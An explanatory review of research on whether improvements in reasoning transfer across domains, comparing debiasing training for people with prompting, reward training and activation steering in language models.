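Models got many visual questions wrong, so a lack of errors to correct can't explain the small gains. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, most often because the model misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. For example, a model asked to count the mugs without steam in the front of a picture may overlook one.

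On a larger set of draft questions, people did best on the visual ones and worst on mathematics and algorithms, while models did best on mathematics and worst on images. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary pictures.

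Eight of the 18 models scored lower on visual questions when they reasoned more, but most of these drops were small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell the most, from 62.1% to 47.9%. Other models improved a great deal, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rose from 35.9% to 55.7%.

These results compare a little reasoning with a lot, so they don't show what happens when a model starts to reason. Kelly and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because they also tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with no reasoning tokens. It scored 14.9% on visual questions without reasoning, 30.5% at low effort and 29.2% at high effort. A little reasoning about images therefore helped this newer model, unlike in the face task, and more reasoning didn't help further.

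## Why gains often stay in the domain where they were found

Extra reasoning helped the models in Kelly and colleagues' test far more with logic than with pictures. Training people to reason better can have similarly uneven results. Suppose a student learns from examples about coin tosses that small samples are unreliable. If the student still knows this two months later, psychologists call it retention. If the student applies it to a similar problem, such as one about dice, that is near transfer. Far transfer is applying it in an unlike setting, such as distrusting a restaurant's perfect rating because only four people have reviewed it. Most people want far transfer from such training, but there is very little research on it.

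### Debiasing courses

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of debiasing training for students, with 10,941 participants. They combined 160 results from 41 of the trials and got an average effect of *g* = 0.26, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.39. Apart from a small correction for sample size,

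*g* = (average of trained group − average of untrained group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. On a test with a standard deviation of 4 points, a *g* of 0.26 is a gain of about one point. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if the training had no effect.

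The true effect could be smaller, because Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every study had an unclear or high risk of bias, here meaning flaws in the research, and that some disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Some errors seemed hard to change, including judging probability by resemblance, as people do in the Linda problem. The review does not show whether the training improves decisions outside the classroom.

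An earlier review, *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021), looked for evidence on that question. It included only studies that either retested people at least two weeks after the training or used a hidden measure of their behaviour in a different, realistic setting. Of 52 articles, 12 qualified. All 12 measured retention, but only one also measured transfer. Eleven tested games or videos, mostly on the same few biases. The review concludes that there is too little evidence to say that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

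The count is low partly because the reviewers defined their subject to exclude studies of better reasoning in general, including some of the best-known work on teaching statistics.

### Teaching statistics

In 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett published experiments on teaching the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are more reliable than small ones. After a short lesson, people used the rule more often on everyday problems, including kinds that the lesson's examples hadn't covered.

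In another of the experiments, the researchers telephoned students who were taking a statistics course, some near the start of term and some near the end, for what seemed to be a sports survey. One question was why baseball players who do brilliantly in their first year often do worse in their second. A statistical answer is that an exceptional year is usually partly due to luck, which seldom repeats. Students near the end of term gave such answers more often than those near the start. Because they had no reason to connect the survey with the course, this is good evidence of far transfer, though it took most of a term's teaching to produce.

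*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) summarises this and other early research. Training reliably improved reasoning in the domain where people learned it, but often failed to carry over to new problems unless it was extensive, like a statistics course, or people knew they were being tested.

Transfer can also fade faster than the lesson. In 1991, Fong and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers with examples from either sport or ability testing. Immediately afterwards, people used it equally well in both subjects. Two weeks later, they did worse in the subject they hadn't practised, although better than people with no training. A test given straight after a lesson may therefore overstate how widely people will apply the lesson later.

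### Games and videos

Shorter training can have lasting effects too. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues had people either watch a video for about 30 minutes or play a computer game for about an hour. Both explained three biases and how to avoid them, and the game also gave players practice and feedback on their decisions. In one game, *Missing*, players search for a neighbour who has disappeared, judging people and testing theories on limited evidence.

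Across two experiments and six biases, the games reduced bias scores by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two to three months later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% at both times. Bias also fell on types of problem that the training hadn't taught, which is evidence of near transfer.

However, everyone in these experiments received some training, so taking the same kind of test repeatedly could explain part of the improvement. In a similar experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, described in Korteling and colleagues' review, people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than immediately afterward. This practice effect was smaller than the effect of the games. Korteling and colleagues also dismiss the results for anchoring because people's answers to the anchoring questions were too inconsistent to give a meaningful score.

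### The racing case

Sellier and colleagues used the game *Missing* in the only test of far transfer that met the review's standard. They offered it to business students at HEC Paris as free training in managerial decision-making. The students also had to solve a business case in an ordinary class, and nobody told them it was connected to the game.

In the case, each student runs a motor racing team and decides whether to enter a race on a cold day. Racing makes financial sense unless the engine is likely to fail. One chart shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed before, with no obvious pattern. A second chart shows the temperatures of races without a failure. Only someone who compares the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in such cold weather, so the team should withdraw. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

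Some students happened to play the game before the case, and the others played it afterwards or not at all. The table shows how many made the wrong choice.

| Students | Trained, chose to race | Untrained, chose to race |
|---|---|---|
| All 290 | 58.8% | 72.2% |
| Played within three days of the case (94) | 48.0% | 72.7% |
| Played within one day of the case (50) | 50.0% | 85.7% |

The difference among all the students is 13.4 percentage points, which is 19% of 72.2%. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally gave the reduction as 29%, and its authors repeated that figure in a popular account in 2024. The abstract on the journal's website now gives 19%. Korteling and colleagues use the 19% figure but misread it as the share of students who showed any transfer.

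The researchers didn't assign the training at random, and students who played before the case scored slightly higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Adjusting for this and for grades, experience and other differences changed the estimate little. The gap was at least as large among students who played within a few days before or after the case, who should have been especially alike.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasted. Students who had played six or seven weeks earlier chose to race 63.2% of the time, nine percentage points below the untrained group, but with only 57 such students, the gap could easily be due to chance.

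It is also uncertain what the students learned. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, but not clearly more against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, which was the decisive evidence. If the game had taught them to look for facts that contradicted their first idea, they should have mentioned temperature more. They may simply have become less willing to argue for the tempting choice. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence didn't explain the result, but they used only one case, in which the cautious choice was right. A second case in which the team should race would help distinguish better judgment from greater caution.

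### National risk analysts

*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested people whose work involves such judgments. The study recruited 71 of the analysts who had contributed to a European country's official risk assessment, more than half of the total, along with 118 master's students. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a lecture on biases and the racing case, which participants worked through together.

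Before and after the training, participants answered questions about how they would test a hypothesis. Some questions concerned national risks such as floods and terrorism, and others were unrelated to risk policy. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs, fell in both groups and on both kinds of question. The analysts were less biased than the students even before the training, including outside their own field, which the researchers hadn't expected.

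This shows that experts can improve their answers in such a test, but it is weak evidence of transfer. The second test came straight after the training and used the same types of question as the first, and there was no untrained group to show the effect of practice alone. People's scores on the risk questions were also only weakly correlated with their scores on the general ones (0.19). Short, imprecise tests may partly explain the weak correlation. But if the two sets of questions measure largely different tendencies, improving on both doesn't show that training reduced a general bias.

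### Forecasting prompts

A simple way to test transfer in a language model is to take prompts that work on one kind of problem and try them on another. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, did this with 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts, some from research on language models and some from research on human judgment. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Claude 3.5.

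The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score, a measure of forecast error. A negative change is an improvement. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
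| Think step by step | −0.011 |
| Criticise your own answer | −0.004 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Beware of anchoring | +0.001 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

Only the last two differed clearly from the plain request, and both made the forecasts worse. When researchers compare 37 prompts, they should expect about two to look significant by chance, so they have to correct for this by using a stricter standard. The main analysis seems to apply this correction twice, which makes the first two prompts look weaker than they should. With a single correction, the better of the two still falls short (p = 0.13). A simpler analysis found small benefits from both, but it didn't account for the same questions recurring across models.

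Telling the models to think step by step improved their forecasting scores by at most about a hundredth of a point, and those scores were only slightly better than always answering 50% would earn. The same instruction had greatly helped other models of that time with school arithmetic.

The prompt to use Bayesian reasoning did harm even though Bayes's rule is the correct way to combine a base rate with new evidence. A model can write down the rule correctly and still invent the numbers it puts into it. The prompt also led to bolder forecasts, on average 20 points away from 50% instead of 13. Bold forecasts are penalized more when they are wrong, but boldness can't be the whole explanation. Forecasts were about 17 points from 50% both with the prompt to think step by step and with the one to propose, evaluate and select, yet only the second prompt did clear harm.

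Combining instructions didn't help either. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts, including some generated by OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, and added the early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini to the models tested. None of the prompts reliably improved the results. A prompt written by expert human forecasters, which asked for several conditional odds, raised the error by 0.023.

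### Training on mathematics

Training can change a model more than a prompt does, so its effects might extend to more domains. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites research in which learning mathematics improved people's general reasoning, and asks whether training on mathematics might do the same for models.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. They trained one version to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, and rewarded another when its own attempts reached the right final answer.

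| Test | Before training | Trained on solutions | Trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| PhD-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Health-care exams | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Recognising hallucinations | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both versions improved greatly at mathematics, but only the one trained with rewards improved on every other test in the table. Huan and colleagues found the same general pattern in more than 20 existing models. They suggest that imitating another model's solutions shifts a model's output on all kinds of tasks. Rewards mostly changed how often the model used words such as "But" and "So", which mark steps in an argument.

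Some of these changes probably concern the form of the answers. The hallucination test normally asks for a yes or no, so guessing should get about half the questions right. A score of 2.3% is too low to be explained only by a worse ability to recognise hallucinations. More likely, the model had learned to write out solutions and often failed to give an answer that the scoring software could recognise. Answering every question as if it were a mathematics problem is still a fault.

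Form can also exaggerate transfer. Huan and colleagues measure it with an index:

transfer = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A third version, trained on solutions without long reasoning, scored 742 on this index for other reasoning tasks, although its average in mathematics rose only from 27.7% to 32.3%. Nearly all of the 742 came from one planning test, on which it improved from 10.7% to 69.3%, while its programming and health-care scores fell. All three trained versions improved by a similar amount on the planning test, so the original model may have had trouble formatting its answers correctly.

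Training a model with rewards doesn't always preserve its knowledge. Yu and colleagues report that three models trained with rewards alone did worse on general-knowledge questions. This finding and Huan and colleagues' can both be right, because Huan and colleagues' tests included little simple recall.

### Correcting one bias and testing another

Debiasing prompts also vary in how widely they work. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues found a large effect on models' tendency to choose the first option in a list but almost none on their tendency to favour one of two products because of its position, even though both errors involve order.

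Prompts from a later part of the study suggest a reason. The prompt for the first error is about order, while the prompt for the second family of biases warns that vivid events can seem more common than they are. If the earlier prompts were similar, the second one warned about a different bias from the one being measured.

The researchers also tried to correct the biases inside two open-weight models. They identified patterns of internal activity that accompanied a bias and subtracted them as the model answered, a method called activation steering. This reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Errors of judgment required a strong correction in the early layers, while social stereotypes and the preference for the first option required only a weak one in the middle layers. In one of the models, correcting errors of judgment lowered performance on other tests by up to 19 percentage points.

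Some evidence suggests wider benefits. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and found that more detailed prompts improved resistance to bias in most cases, by up to 14.9%. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, turned five methods for reducing people's prejudices into examples, training and instructions for revision. These reduced bias by up to 14.8% on dimensions the method hadn't covered. But transfer from one form of stereotyping to another is a smaller step than transfer to a very different kind of problem. Both figures are the best results, not averages.

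### Four explanations

Gains might fail to spread because people or models lack a necessary rule, don't recognise when to use it, or can't check their answers, or because the gains were never general. Each explanation fits some of the evidence, but they don't apply equally to people and models.

#### The rule is missing

People can't apply a rule they haven't learned, which fits both Lawson and colleagues' findings and the success of statistics courses. It also means that a course on one rule won't help with a problem that needs a different one.

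But people also make mistakes when they know the rule. Morewedge and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' preferences between treatments depended on whether the researchers described the results as survival rates or death rates. Patients made the same error. The doctors must have known that a 90% survival rate means a 10% death rate, so teaching them this would have added nothing.

Not having learned the rules is an even less likely explanation for language models. The models that forecast worse when told to use Bayesian reasoning had almost certainly been trained on many explanations of Bayes's rule. They lacked recent news about the events they were forecasting, and none of the prompts supplied it.

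#### The occasion goes unrecognised

Someone may know a rule and not realise that it applies. *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) quotes Kahneman as saying that training might help people respond to cues to reason, but that "the world doesn't provide cues". A lack of cues would explain why early training often worked only when people knew they were taking a test.

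If gains stay in one domain because people don't recognise the same problem in a different form, practice at recognising it should help. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, tested this with 154 people and ten biases. They encouraged some people to look for similarities between situations in which a bias occurs, and taught others what the biases were and how to avoid them. According to Korteling and colleagues, four weeks later the first method had improved the combined score for four statistical biases, though not for any single bias. Of those who had practised comparing situations for the statistical biases, 58% said they remembered deciding something differently because of the training, compared with 32% of the others. These figures are only self-reports, but they fit the explanation.

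The racing case shows that people can sometimes apply what they have learned without a cue. *Missing* had taught students to look for contrary evidence in three rather different kinds of problem, which may have helped them recognise a fourth.

If the main difficulty were recognizing when to use a method, prompts should carry over to new domains better than lessons do, because a prompt supplies that information. The forecasting results suggest that the information isn't enough. The model trained on worked solutions may instead have used a method it had learned for mathematics on questions that didn't need it.

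#### Answers are hard to check

A method is easier to learn and use when its results are easy to check. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge. They forecast rain constantly and find out within a day whether it fell. In personnel evaluation and parole decisions, where it can take years to learn whether a decision was right, even highly trained professionals do worse than very simple mathematical models.

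Models' reviews likewise helped most with logical formulas, which are easy to check. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known. In Schoenegger and colleagues' second study, o1 and GPT-4o, which both had training data up to October 2023, had average Brier scores of 0.216 and 0.208. The skill that made o1 much better at mathematics gave it no visible advantage in forecasting. But the study wasn't designed to compare models, and 100 questions are too few to detect a small difference.

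The results for rewards in Huan and colleagues' experiment only partly fit this explanation. The model's scores rose by 11 points on programming, where it can trace what its code would do, and by less than three on health-care exams, which depend more on recall. But the model also got better at answering questions about a conversation. Such experiments can't settle how far reasoning transfers to questions without a known answer, because researchers need an answer key to measure accuracy.

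#### The gain was specific to the test

People may learn how to answer a particular kind of question without changing how they think. Korteling and colleagues suspect that trainees often learn such a "trick". In *Missing*, one exercise teaches players which cards to turn over to test a rule. A player can remember the right cards without becoming more open to evidence against a political belief. The racing case looked nothing like the exercises, so it counts against the strongest version of this explanation, but it is only one case.

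This explanation applies to a large share of the published gains for models, because researchers often measured those gains against a prompt that forbade reasoning or on questions to which they had added a misleading sentence. Ordinary questions have no such ban or added sentence, so these gains can't spread to them.

### Remembered lessons and repeated prompts

People can forget a lesson in the months after training, but a prompted model doesn't have this problem because a user can attach the same prompt to every question. For people, the closest equivalent to a prompt is a checklist, which they can also use whenever they need it. The SLOW checklist didn't measurably improve diagnoses, so a timely reminder isn't enough if it doesn't give people something useful to do.

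Prompts have a different weakness because developers keep replacing the models they were tested on. "Think step by step" lost most of its value as models changed, and having the model rewrite a question to remove bias helped GPT-4o but not GPT-3.5. In *CogBias*, the internal patterns that went with a bias in one model barely resembled those in another, as expected for models trained separately, so researchers had to find a separate correction for each model. Prompts therefore need retesting on each new model, just as trained people need retesting after several months.
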